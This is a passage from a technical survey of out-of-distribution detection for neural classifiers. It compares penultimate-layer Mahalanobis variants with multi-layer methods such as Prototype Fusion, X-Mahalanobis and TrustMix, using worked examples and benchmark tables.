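In the earlier two-channel example, with variances of 4 and 0.25 and equally common classes, the weights are $w_A = (1, 0)$ and $w_B = (0, 16)$. Without the shared $\log q_k$, the constants are $b_A = -2$ and $b_B = -32$. The input (4, 2) gets logits of 2 and 0, so the probability of $A$ is 88%.

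### What the link does not establish

The derivation shows that Gaussian features lead to a softmax classifier. Justifying the detector requires the converse, that a trained softmax classifier has Gaussian features. Lee and colleagues conclude only that the features might be Gaussian.

The reverse does not hold. Take any overall distribution of features $p(z)$, however irregular, and any softmax $p(k\mid z)$, and define the classes by

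$$p(z\mid k) = \frac{p(z)\,p(k\mid z)}{q_k}, \qquad q_k = \int p(z)\,p(k\mid z)\,dz$$

The posterior for these classes is exactly the chosen softmax, so a perfect softmax classifier is compatible with any overall distribution of features. OOD detection depends on how common $z$ is, but the classifier's output only reflects how likely the classes are relative to one another at $z$.

The term that cancels matters most for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. In the example, (40, 0) gets logits of 38 and −32, and (8, 0) gets 6 and −32. The softmax gives $A$ an even higher probability for (40, 0) than for (8, 0), although the squared distance to $A$ is 324 for (40, 0) and 4 for (8, 0).

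For the same reason, classification accuracy is weak evidence for the Gaussian model. Lee and colleagues support the model by noting that labelling inputs by the nearest class is about as accurate as using the softmax, but choosing the nearest class does not involve the cancelled term either. Their result suggests that the means and covariance put the boundaries between classes in roughly the right places. It does not show whether the density falls away from each mean as a Gaussian's would.

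The argument also applies only to the penultimate layer. Earlier layers are followed by further convolutions and ReLUs, so the logits are not a linear function of their features, and the softmax gives no reason to expect Gaussian classes there. Early layers may still be useful, but the case for using a Mahalanobis score there has to rest on its results, as it largely does at the penultimate layer too.

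### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Three refinements keep to the penultimate layer and change only the score. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, started from a failure on inputs that closely resemble the training data. They split the squared distance into contributions from separate directions:

$$d(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

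Here the directions are the eigenvectors of the shared covariance, $\lambda_j$ is the variance within classes along direction $j$, and $l_j$ is the input's distance from the class mean along that direction. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD, the OOD images were clearly farther from the class mean than the CIFAR-100 images only along the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions gave similar distances for both datasets but added a large amount to every total, which masked the difference.

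The remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to the whole training set, without class labels, and subtract the distance to it:

$$d_k^{\text{rel}}(z) = d_k(z) - d_0(z)$$

The score is again the negative of the smallest value across the classes. The labelled and unlabelled Gaussians are nearly the same along directions that do not distinguish the classes, so their contributions there largely cancel. Up to constants, the score compares how well the closest class's Gaussian fits the input with how well the Gaussian for the whole training set does.

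In the running example, the unlabelled Gaussian has its mean at (2, 2), and its covariance includes the spread between $A$ and $B$:

| Feature vector | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to the whole training set | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 4 | 4.9 | −0.9 |
| (4, 2) | 16 | 0.9 | 15.1 |
| (40, 0) | 324 | 308.9 | 15.1 |

The ambiguous input (4, 2) now stands out, because it is typical of the training set as a whole but of neither class. The extreme input (40, 0) loses nearly all of its distance and is scored as no more unusual than (4, 2). The subtraction helps detect near-OOD inputs, but it can weaken the response to inputs far from all the training data.

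Ren and colleagues measured the following AUROCs, where the networks in the first three rows learned from scratch and those in the last three started from pre-trained models and had further training on the ID data:

| ID data, OOD data and network | Plain | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Genomic sequences, convolutional network | 53.1% | 69.0% |
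| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| Genomic sequences, BERT | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| User requests by intent, BERT | 97.9% | 97.6% |

The relative distance loses its advantage over the plain distance for the vision transformer and for user requests. Ren and colleagues conjecture that training on labelled data had already removed most of the directions that do not distinguish classes. Their conjecture fits the results for the same BERT model before that training, when it scored 75.5% on user requests with the plain distance and 92.0% with the relative one.

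### Mahalanobis++ and the Gaussian assumption

Müller and Hein arrived at Mahalanobis++, which scales features to length 1, by testing the Gaussian assumption. If a class were Gaussian in a space of many dimensions, its feature vectors would have similar lengths, because the fluctuations of the separate channels would largely average out. They drew samples from the Gaussians fitted to the features of SwinV2-B, which has 1,024 channels, and the samples' lengths varied little. The lengths of the real training features varied far more, both within and between classes.

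They also tested whether the classes share one covariance, using a score that is zero if every class's covariance equals the pooled covariance. SwinV2-B scored 0.26 before scaling and 0.12 after. A vision transformer trained with augreg, a tuned mix of augmentation and regularisation, scored 0.05 both times. It is one of the networks on which plain Mahalanobis distance already worked well.

Müller and Hein also tested the effect of length alone by multiplying the features of OOD images by a constant and leaving the ID features unchanged. The SwinV2 detector rejected every OOD image when the length was doubled and accepted all of them when it was halved. Scaling all feature vectors to the same length removes this dependence. On NINCO, a near-OOD dataset with ID objects removed, this scaling cut the FPR95 of SwinV2-B from 58.2% to 31.3%.

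The averages over 44 ImageNet models also show how the two refinements compare:

| Score at the penultimate layer | FPR95, near-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 29.1% |
| Relative | 58.8% | 30.5% |
| Scaled to length 1 | 52.9% | 23.0% |
| Relative and scaled | 53.3% | 29.3% |

The relative distance helps with near-OOD inputs and does slightly worse on far-OOD ones, as the worked example would suggest. Scaling helps with both kinds of input, and combining it with the relative distance is no better than scaling alone.

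Scaling does not help every network. In an ordinary ResNet-50, it improved near-OOD detection by 10 points but made far-OOD detection 11 points worse, and overall FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Cosine similarity also had a slightly lower FPR95 than Mahalanobis++ on NINCO for two of the 44 models.

Mahalanobis++ outperformed more than a dozen other methods on 30 of the 44 models. Those methods all use the penultimate features, the logits or both. The comparison is therefore strong evidence about how to score the penultimate layer, but it does not test whether earlier layers would add anything.

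### MahaVar and the distances to the other classes

MahaVar adds the variance of the class distances to the score, and Kim and Yoon also give a theoretical reason to expect this variance to be high for ID inputs. They assume that the class means are all the same distance $s$ apart and that every ID feature vector lies within a fixed radius, smaller than $s/2$, of its own class mean. Each ID input is then less than $s/2$ from its own class mean and more than $s/2$ from every other, so one distance is always smaller than the rest. However, the theorem uses straight-line distance, while the detector uses Mahalanobis distance.

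The number of classes also matters. In the ideal case, an ID input is at distance 0 from its own class mean and $s$ from the other $K-1$, which gives a variance of

$$s^2\,\frac{K-1}{K^2}$$

This is $0.09\,s^2$ with 10 classes and about $0.001\,s^2$ with 1,000. An input equally far from all the means has a variance of zero in both cases. One small distance among a thousand barely changes the variance, so ordinary variation in the other distances can more easily hide its effect.

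Even so, Kim and Yoon report that MahaVar had the best average AUROC and FPR95 of the detectors they compared on ImageNet, across a ResNet-50 and two transformers. It also came first on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it beat the other Mahalanobis detectors but not every detector compared.

### Neural collapse as an objection

This layer is attractive because its classes are compact, but that compactness is also the main reason to distrust it. Complete neural collapse removes all variation within each class, aligns the classifier's weight vectors with the class means (each taken relative to the overall mean), and makes the classifier choose the class with the nearest mean.

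Real networks only approach this state. In the limit, the features of a training image would depend only on its class. Ten class means differ from one another along at most nine directions, so a collapsed CIFAR-10 network would use only nine of its 512 penultimate dimensions to tell training images apart.

The definition of collapse does not specify where OOD inputs end up. If they fall between the class means, collapse makes them easier to detect, and MahaVar relies on this. If the network has learned to discard whatever makes an input unusual, the input can land on a class mean, and then no score computed at this layer will detect it.

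Earlier layers could still hold information that a late layer has lost. Two images with identical activations at one layer have identical activations at every later layer, so a difference that disappears never returns. This applies to the full activations but not to pooled feature vectors, because pooling an early layer can discard details of position that later layers still use. A classifier may not need to keep information about a pacemaker in a chest X-ray, for example, and Anthony and Kamnitsas got poor results from the last layer on such images.

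In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested the objection by making the classes more compact with CenterLoss, an extra training penalty that pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss and used house numbers, 50 classes from CIFAR-100 and random noise as the OOD sets.

| | With CenterLoss | Without CenterLoss |
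|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| AUROC, house numbers | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 classes | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| AUROC, noise | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Average AUROC | 93.7% | 94.8% |

Ray bases the conclusion that CenterLoss significantly harms OOD detection on a 1.2-point difference between one training run with CenterLoss and one without. When Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five random seeds, the average AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If runs without CenterLoss vary as much, two independent runs would typically differ by about 1.2 points even if CenterLoss had no effect.

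The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the penultimate layer, because Ray's detector joins features from two depths and passes three different scores to a small network trained on house numbers and noise.

Other results suggest that compact training often makes the score less reliable without removing the information from the features. In the genomics experiment by Ren and colleagues, the AUROC of the plain distance reached 66.2% early in training and then fell to 53.1%, while classification accuracy kept rising. The AUROC of the relative distance improved and then levelled off, ending at 69.0%. Both scores use the same features, so the features still contained a difference that the plain distance did not detect.

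Müller and Hein report a similar comparison for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. With plain Mahalanobis distance, supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away, gave a detection AUROC of 64.2%, compared with 91.5% after ordinary training. Scaling the features to length 1 reversed the ranking, with the contrastive network reaching 96.8% and the ordinary one 93.6%.

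### Why published baselines disagree

Different network weights could account for much of the 20-point gap between the plain Mahalanobis baselines in Dadalto and colleagues (63.5%) and Gul and colleagues (83.6%). ResNet-50 is an architecture, and many different sets of trained weights, called checkpoints, share it. Müller and Hein ran the same detector on two of these checkpoints, with the same five OOD sets, and the results differed by 34 points. The detector scored 86.5% with a checkpoint from a newer training recipe in the torchvision library and 52.9%, close to chance, with one from supervised contrastive training.

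The training recipe is therefore a likely cause. Dadalto and colleagues used a checkpoint with 75.9% classification accuracy, while Müller and Hein used the torchvision checkpoint, which reaches 80.9%. But accuracy alone does not predict the result, since the contrastive checkpoint has 78.7% accuracy and does worst of the three.

The choice of OOD data also matters a great deal. The 63.5% is an average of very different results:

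| OOD data | AUROC in Dadalto and colleagues |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 63.0% |
| SUN (scenes) | 50.8% |
| Places (scenes) | 50.4% |
| Textures | 89.8% |

Müller and Hein use iNaturalist and Textures but neither scene dataset. Leaving out the scene datasets would raise the average in Dadalto and colleagues to 76.4% with the same network and detector. The choice of datasets cannot explain the gap to Gul and colleagues, who use the same four as Dadalto and colleagues.

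Pooling is a less likely cause. Dadalto and colleagues apply maximum pooling only where a layer's output needs reducing, and a ResNet-50 already averages its last feature maps into a vector. A general fault in their implementation also seems unlikely, because the same baseline reached 88.2% on their vision transformer. Details such as how the code inverts a covariance matrix over 2,048 channels could still matter. Running both baselines on one checkpoint would show how much such details affect the result.

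The problem also occurs outside ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, Lee and colleagues report 93.9% for penultimate-layer Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-34, while Ray reports 60.7% on a ResNet-18.

A multi-layer detector may therefore beat plain Mahalanobis distance by a wide margin because the plain distance works poorly on that checkpoint. Scaling the features is a way to check this that takes little compute. On the contrastive ResNet-50, scaling raised the AUROC from 52.9% to 89.2% without using any other layer.

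## The view that every layer should be scored and the scores added

A better score can improve a detector at the penultimate layer, but it cannot recover information that the layer no longer holds. Earlier layers respond more to colour and texture, so they may still detect a grainy photograph, an unfamiliar scanner or an odd surface. Since nobody knows in advance which kind of anomaly will appear, proponents suggest scoring many layers and adding the scores.

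Lee and colleagues found some support for this view when they computed a separate Mahalanobis score at each block of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Early blocks often separated CIFAR-10 images from Tiny ImageNet images and LSUN scenes better than the final features did. Part of that success may be spurious, because an early layer could be detecting the resizing artefacts that Zhang and colleagues found in versions of both Tiny ImageNet and LSUN.

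In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) report that the intermediate layers of large pre-trained models carry varied signals of a shift in the data. Adding selected layers improved detection by up to 10% on far-OOD benchmarks and over 7% on near-OOD ones, compared with the best earlier training-free methods. The project page describes models like CLIP, which learn from images paired with captions, as uniquely suited to combining layers. Gul and colleagues note that the method helps less on networks whose layers resemble one another.

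### What a sum can gain and lose

A simple model shows when adding scores should help. Suppose the ID scores at each of $L$ layers follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the OOD scores follow the same distribution shifted down by $\delta$. If the scores of any two layers have correlation $\rho$, the sum has a gap of $L\delta$ between the two groups, and

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{standard deviation}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{L}{1+(L-1)\rho}}$$

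Dividing this ratio by $\sqrt{2}$ and applying the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian gives the AUROC. With $\delta = 1.5\,\sigma$, the results are:

| Scores in the sum | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One informative layer | 86% |
| Three informative layers, independent | 97% |
| Three informative layers, correlation 0.5 | 90% |
| One informative layer and two uninformative ones, independent | 73% |

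Adding the scores works best when several layers respond to the same input for different reasons. The gain shrinks when the layers largely duplicate one another. If only one layer responds, the others contribute only noise, and the sum does worse than that layer alone. A detector that adds every layer's score therefore loses some accuracy on inputs that one well-chosen layer would catch, but it may catch inputs that this layer would miss.

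### Layers of different width

Raw Mahalanobis scores from different layers are not on the same scale. With the tied covariance $\hat\Sigma$ estimated from $N$ training images, the average squared distance of those images to their own class means at a layer with $D$ channels is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{y_i}(x_i) = \operatorname{tr}\big(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Sigma\big) = D$$

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The identity holds for any distribution with an invertible covariance matrix. For new inputs from a Gaussian class with known mean and covariance, the expected squared distance is also $D$. A typical image therefore has a squared distance of about 64 at a 64-channel layer and about 512 at a 512-channel layer.

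Adding a constant to every score leaves their order unchanged, so the difference in averages does no harm by itself. The problem is the difference in spread. For Gaussian features, the squared distance has variance $2D$, so its standard deviation is about 11 at the narrow layer and 32 at the wide one. An input that is three standard deviations too far away at the narrow layer adds 34 to the total, which ordinary variation at the wide layer can easily hide.

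Scaling every feature vector to length 1, as Müller and Hein do, does not solve this problem. It corrects for differences in length within a layer, but the identity also holds for the scaled features, so their average squared distance is still $D$.

Dividing each distance by the number of channels brings every average to 1, but it overcorrects the spread. The standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{2/D}$, or 0.18 at the narrow layer and 0.06 at the wide one, so the narrow layer now has nearly three times the influence. Standardising the layer scores avoids this:

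$$\tilde M_\ell(x) = \frac{M_\ell(x) - m_\ell}{s_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ and $s_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer score over ID images. Held-out images are preferable, because training images lie slightly closer to the averages that they helped to form. Standardising requires no OOD examples and works with any similarity measure. It also gives a useless layer the same influence as a useful one.

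Cosines have a fixed range, between 0 and 1 for features that follow a ReLU, so a layer cannot dominate the sum just because it is wide. But their spread can still differ between layers. For example, if ID cosines at an early layer have a mean of 0.990 and a standard deviation of 0.003, an OOD image that scores 0.980 there is more than three standard deviations below the mean. Yet in a sum, that gap of 0.01 would be hard to detect next to a late layer whose ID cosines have a standard deviation of 0.03.

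The raw sum of distances has a theoretical justification. If the layers' features were Gaussian and independent across layers within each class, the sum of the squared distances to one class would equal minus twice the joint log density of all the features, up to a constant. In *MM++*, Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026) object to the independence assumption, which is implausible because later layers compute their outputs from those of earlier layers.

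### The feature ensemble of 2018

Lee and colleagues combined layers in their original Mahalanobis detector, under the name feature ensemble. Their algorithm takes each block of the network in turn:

1. Pool the activations at the end of the block and find the class $\hat c$ with the smallest distance $d_{\ell,\hat c}(x)$.
2. Change the input slightly so as to reduce that distance: $\hat x_\ell = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x d_{\ell,\hat c}(x)\big)$.
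3. Run the changed input through the network and record the layer score $M_\ell = -\min_k d_{\ell,k}(\hat x_\ell)$.

The second step, as at the penultimate layer, moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ against the sign of the gradient $\nabla_x$. Anthony and Kamnitsas explain that this helps because the distance typically responds more strongly to the change for ID inputs than for OOD ones. Each layer has its own gradient and changed image, so the extra computation grows with the number of layers. The final score is the weighted sum of the layer scores, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$.

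Lee and colleagues tested the two techniques separately on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD data:

| Layers scored | Input change | AUROC | TNR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | No | 93.92% | 54.51% |
| Penultimate only | Yes | 98.30% | 92.26% |
| All blocks | No | 98.37% | 91.45% |
| All blocks | Yes | 99.14% | 96.42% |

The ensemble alone cut the share of house numbers that the detector accepted from 45% to 9%. But changing the input did just as well with a single layer, so this result is weak evidence that earlier layers hold information the late features lack. Using both techniques reduced the share to under 4%, so their effects don't fully overlap.

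With both techniques, the detector also did well on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, a harder case. Its TNR was 91.9% on house numbers and 90.9% on both Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. ODIN, an earlier detector that changes the input to raise the softmax confidence, reached 62.7%, 49.2% and 45.6% on the same three datasets.

The weights $\alpha_\ell$ correct for differences in scale, because a layer with large distances can receive a small weight. Lee and colleagues fitted them by logistic regression on 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, and in these tests the OOD images came from the same dataset as the test images. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) has no OOD examples for fitting the weights, so it drops the ensemble and scores one late layer. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) includes the ensemble as a baseline and fits the weights using slightly altered inputs in place of OOD data.

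### How Prototype Fusion adds cosines

Prototype Fusion, the method of Gul and colleagues, needs no fitted weights. It takes the maximum cosine similarity $m_\ell(x)$ at the end of each of a network's last three stages and averages the results:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_\ell w_\ell\, m_\ell(x)}{\sum_\ell w_\ell}, \qquad \text{OOD score} = 1 - s(x)$$

Gul and colleagues set all the weights $w_\ell$ equal in their main experiments. An input whose best cosines at the three stages are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 has an average of 0.90 and an OOD score of 0.10. If 95% of held-out ID images have an average of 0.93 or more, the detector flags this input.

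Prototype Fusion takes the maximum over classes at each stage before averaging over stages, so an input can match different classes at different stages. Suppose an input has cosines of 0.95 with the "cat" mean and 0.80 with the "truck" mean at one stage, and the reverse at the next. Its average over these two stages is 0.95, the same as for an input that matches "cat" at 0.95 in both. Averaging each class over the stages first and then taking the maximum would lower the score to 0.875 because the stages disagree. At early stages, where the class means lie close together, the order should make little difference.

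Prototype Fusion uses three of a ResNet's four stages, a compromise between one layer and every layer. It leaves out the earliest stage, where one would expect the most detail about colour and texture. Its results therefore support using middle and late layers together but provide little evidence about the shallowest ones.

Gul and colleagues tested this choice by comparing all three stages with the last one alone. Using all three gave a higher AUROC and a lower FPR95 with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k as the ID data. They also tried giving the largest weight to the earliest, the middle or the deepest stage, but equal weights did best on all three datasets. Equal weights also have the advantage of not being chosen to suit a particular set of OOD images. However, the comparison covers only four weightings of three stages, so it does not show how to weight a dozen layers, some of which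 may be uninformative.

The method also needs few labelled images. On CIFAR-100, 5% of the training set, or 25 images per class, brought most of the gain. On ImageNet-1k, the FPR95 kept falling as the number of images grew.

### Where Prototype Fusion wins and loses

Prototype Fusion does best on OOD images that look clearly different from the training data. Gul and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on five collections of scenes, textures and living species. With a ResNet-18, Prototype Fusion's average AUROC was 95.0%, compared with 92.7% for ESOOD, which trains a separate outlier detector at each of several depths and picks a layer for each input. With a DenseNet-100, it was 96.1%, compared with 95.1% for ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far the penultimate features deviate from their usual directions.

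The picture changes when CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 serve as OOD data for each other. The table compares AUROCs with those of plain softmax confidence:

| Network and ID data | OOD data | Softmax confidence | Prototype Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.76% | 87.94% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 93.60% | 98.94% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.62% | 74.47% |
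| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 72.92% | 95.52% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.78% | 88.34% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 93.46% | 98.74% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.72% | 67.57% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 79.82% | 96.33% |

Prototype Fusion detects house numbers far better than softmax confidence in all four cases, but does worse on the near-OOD data in three of them. The dilution argument predicts this pattern. The two CIFAR datasets share a style, so earlier stages have little to distinguish them by and mostly add noise. The table cannot confirm that explanation, because the two methods differ in more than the number of layers they use. A comparison with cosine similarity at the last stage alone, restricted to the near-OOD sets, would be more informative.

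Averaging over near and far OOD data hides these losses. With the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, Prototype Fusion and ESOOD have almost the same average AUROC (85.00% and 84.99%), yet ESOOD is five points better on CIFAR-10 and five points worse on house numbers. For the DenseNet-100 trained on CIFAR-100, Gul and colleagues report an average of 88.90% for Prototype Fusion, but the two columns it summarises average 81.95%. The corrected figure puts Prototype Fusion behind LaREx (84.31%), ESOOD (84.01%) and ViM (82.67%). The ESOOD and ViM averages given here are corrected in the same way.

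LaREx is also the closest competitor on ImageNet-1k. It runs parts of a network repeatedly with random activations switched off and models the uncertainty in the features. These are the results for a ResNet-50, with AUROC first and FPR95 second:

| OOD data | Mahalanobis | LaREx | Prototype Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN (scenes) | 79.60% / 54.97% | 82.98% / 61.14% | 80.68% / 59.27% |
| Places (scenes) | 77.26% / 65.66% | 85.60% / 70.07% | 77.68% / 66.02% |
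| iNaturalist | 90.48% / 29.89% | 91.02% / 30.78% | 93.56% / 27.25% |
| Textures | 87.13% / 53.09% | 96.34% / 20.49% | 96.08% / 19.55% |
| Average | 83.62% / 50.90% | 88.99% / 45.62% | 87.00% / 43.02% |

LaREx ranks the images better overall, but Prototype Fusion accepts fewer OOD images at the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images. About two-thirds of Prototype Fusion's gain in AUROC over the Mahalanobis baseline comes from Textures, which would be expected if earlier stages contribute information about surfaces. On the two scene datasets, its AUROC is almost the same as the baseline's and its FPR95 is slightly worse.

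Several other baselines failed on this ResNet-50. ReAct, which caps unusually high activations, had an average AUROC of 26.6%, far below chance. On RegNet, another convolutional network, ReAct came first with 92.9%, ahead of LaREx with 90.5% and Prototype Fusion with 89.4%. Prototype Fusion is steadier than ReAct across these networks, but beating ReAct on the ResNet-50 is weak evidence that it is the better method.

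### X-Mahalanobis and blended features

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Mahalanobis*, combine the layers of a transformer before measuring any distance. Their method calculates an importance weight $\alpha_\ell$ for each layer, mixes the feature vectors into one and takes the Mahalanobis distance in the blended space. If the mixture is a weighted sum, the feature vector is

$$\bar z(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, z_\ell(x)$$

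Hossain and colleagues instead describe X-Mahalanobis as a weighted sum of distances, with the minimum over classes taken at the end:

$$S(x) = -\min_k \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, d_{\ell,k}(x)$$

Blending the layers' features into one vector and measuring its distance from the class average is different from adding up the distances measured at each layer. Suppose one channel is 2 above its class average at one layer and 2 below it at the next. With equal weights, the deviations cancel in the blended vector, whereas the squared distances are both positive and add up. Hossain and colleagues report that X-Mahalanobis requires all layers to have the same width. Only blending would need that, since distances can be added across layers of any width. Blending suits a standard vision transformer, where every layer has the same number of channels and adds its result to a running vector, so a given channel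 keeps a related meaning from one layer to the next.

The comparison by Hossain and colleagues includes X-Mahalanobis and Mahalanobis++, the penultimate-layer detector that scales features to length 1. The averages below give AUROC first and FPR95 second:

| Network and ID data | Mahalanobis++ | X-Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1k | 89.8% / 46.9% | 94.3% / 25.5% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-LT | 80.2% / 59.7% | 83.5% / 48.0% |
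| EVA02-S14, ImageNet-LT | 79.2% / 56.5% | 80.1% / 57.0% |

ImageNet-LT is a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Its OOD sets include corrupted and restyled pictures of the training classes, which helps explain the lower scores in the last two rows.

The large gain in the first row does not come from the extra layers alone, because X-Mahalanobis also fine-tunes the model on the ID data. Fine-tuning took about 29 hours in this setting, while preparing Mahalanobis++ took 16 seconds. A fair test of the extra layers would apply Mahalanobis++ to the penultimate layer of the fine-tuned network. Hossain and colleagues took the ImageNet-1k figures for X-Mahalanobis from the original paper instead of running the method themselves. On EVA02-S14, a different transformer, the advantage shrinks to one point of AUROC and disappears in FPR95.

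### TrustMix and the use of a summed distance

A detector normally ends in a decision to accept or reject. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, use the combined distance to adjust the prediction itself. They compute a squared Mahalanobis distance $D_j(x)$ after each of $m$ blocks and take the plain average:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} D_j(x)$$

TrustMix then mixes the model's predicted distribution $p_f$ with a fallback distribution $p_0$:

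$$p(y\mid x) = T(x)\,p_f(y\mid x) + \big(1-T(x)\big)\,p_0(y\mid x), \qquad T(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,g(D(x))}}$$

The function $g$ is a small neural network with positive weights, so it can only increase with $D$. As an input moves away from the training data, $T$ falls towards zero and the output approaches the fallback. In classification, Ziomek and colleagues mix the logits instead of the probabilities, and they centre the fallback on the model's average logits over the training set. They fit $g$ using only held-out ID data. This works because even ID images vary in distance. Removing the most distant images from the fitting data usually hurt results more than removing the same number at random.

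The distance is simpler than the ones in OOD detectors. It uses one mean and one covariance per block for the whole training set, with no class averages, so the same formula works for regression. However, inputs that fall between classes can seem typical of the training data. In the earlier two-channel example, (4, 2) has a squared distance of 16 to its nearest class but only 0.9 to the training set as a whole.

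TrustMix also does not correct for layer width. A ResNet-152 has 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels at the ends of its four stages, so with one number per channel the last stage contributes 53% of the average distance on the training data. Every block in a ViT-B/16 has the same width, so this problem does not arise there.

The classification tests used heavily corrupted images of the training classes, which still have a correct label. Ziomek and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The table also includes temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one fitted constant.

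| Network and data | Unmodified | Temperature scaling | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 28.8% | 22.5% | 19.2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 33.2% | 18.5% | 17.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 2.8% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 4.0% | 18.3% | 6.9% |

TrustMix beats temperature scaling in every row, though only slightly on VGG16. On ResNet-152, it cuts calibration error on ordinary images from 13.2% to 1.7%, but is worse calibrated on corrupted images than the unmodified network.

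A regression task on face photographs shows more clearly how much the distance helps. Ziomek and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood on corrupted images, where lower values mean better predictions. Rescaling the model's uncertainty by one constant gave a median of 7.63. Letting the rescaling depend on $D(x)$ reduced this to 2.12, and TrustMix, which uses the same distance, reached 1.57. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the averaged distance at all. Ziomek and colleagues report that intermediate layers improve this signal in deeper networks, but they give no figures for the last layer alone.

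## The view that layers should be modelled together

Adding layer scores ignores how the scores vary together. Suppose a detector has two layer scores, each standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over ID images, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. An image that scores high at one layer then usually scores high at the other. An input that scores +1.5 at the first layer and −1.5 at the second breaks this pattern, but neither score is unusual by itself, and their sum is 0, the average for ID images.

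The combination, however, is very unusual. For scores $a$ and $b$ with correlation $\rho$, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is

$$\frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25}{0.19} = 45$$

If the scores are Gaussian, 95% of in-distribution images have a distance below 5.99, and fewer than one in a billion reach 45. Squaring the scores before adding them doesn't help, because the sum is then 4.5, still below the limit.

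A joint distance can also miss inputs that a sum would catch. An input that scores −2 at both layers has a lower sum than 98% of ID images, but its joint distance is only 4.2, because the two scores normally rise and fall together and the distance gives little weight to a shift of both in the same direction. The distance also increases as much for unusually high scores as for unusually low ones. Modelling the layers together therefore helps when OOD inputs break the usual relation between layers, but it can hurt when they lower every score.

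### An input's scores as a curve

Dadalto and colleagues argue that the path an input takes through the network shows whether it is typical. They plot each image's softmax-weighted projections (six on ResNet-50) against depth to form a curve. In these plots, ID curves follow a regular trend, while OOD curves differ from it in both height and shape.

The detector then works in three steps:

1. Compute the curve of every training image and record the largest score $m_j$ at each layer $j$.
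2. Divide every training curve by these maxima and average the results to get a reference curve $\bar u$.
3. Divide a new input's curve by the same maxima and take its inner product with the reference curve.

With $d_j(x)$ as the score at layer $j$, the final score is

$$s(x) = \sum_j \frac{d_j(x)}{m_j}\,\bar u_j$$

The method needs no OOD examples. It doesn't need many training curves either, as one in a hundred already gave very good results.

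### Why the curve method is still a sum

Once the training curves are available, $\bar u_j$ and $m_j$ are constants, so the score is a weighted sum of the layer scores with fixed weights $\bar u_j/m_j$. Dadalto and colleagues remark that their method is equivalent to a linear model. They also attribute its success to the statistical dependence between layers, but the weights contain no information about that dependence. Shuffling the training scores among the images, separately at each layer, would remove the correlations but leave every mean and maximum unchanged, so the detector would be the same. Changing the order of the layers would have no effect either.

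The method therefore misses inputs like the one in the opening example. If the reference curve is (0.5, 0.5), an input with the rescaled curve (0.8, 0.2) gets a score of 0.5, the same as an input that matches the reference. With six layer scores, a curve can vary in five independent directions without changing the score.

In practice, the method adds layer scores, as some other detectors do, and contributes a way to set the weights from ID data alone. One weakness is that a single extreme training image can set a layer's maximum. If it doubles that maximum but barely changes the mean, the layer's weight falls to a quarter of its previous value.

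Dadalto and colleagues compared several ways of combining the same layer scores on a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet-1k. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer alone | 95.2% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
| Curve method | 92.8% | 92.1% | 87.3% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
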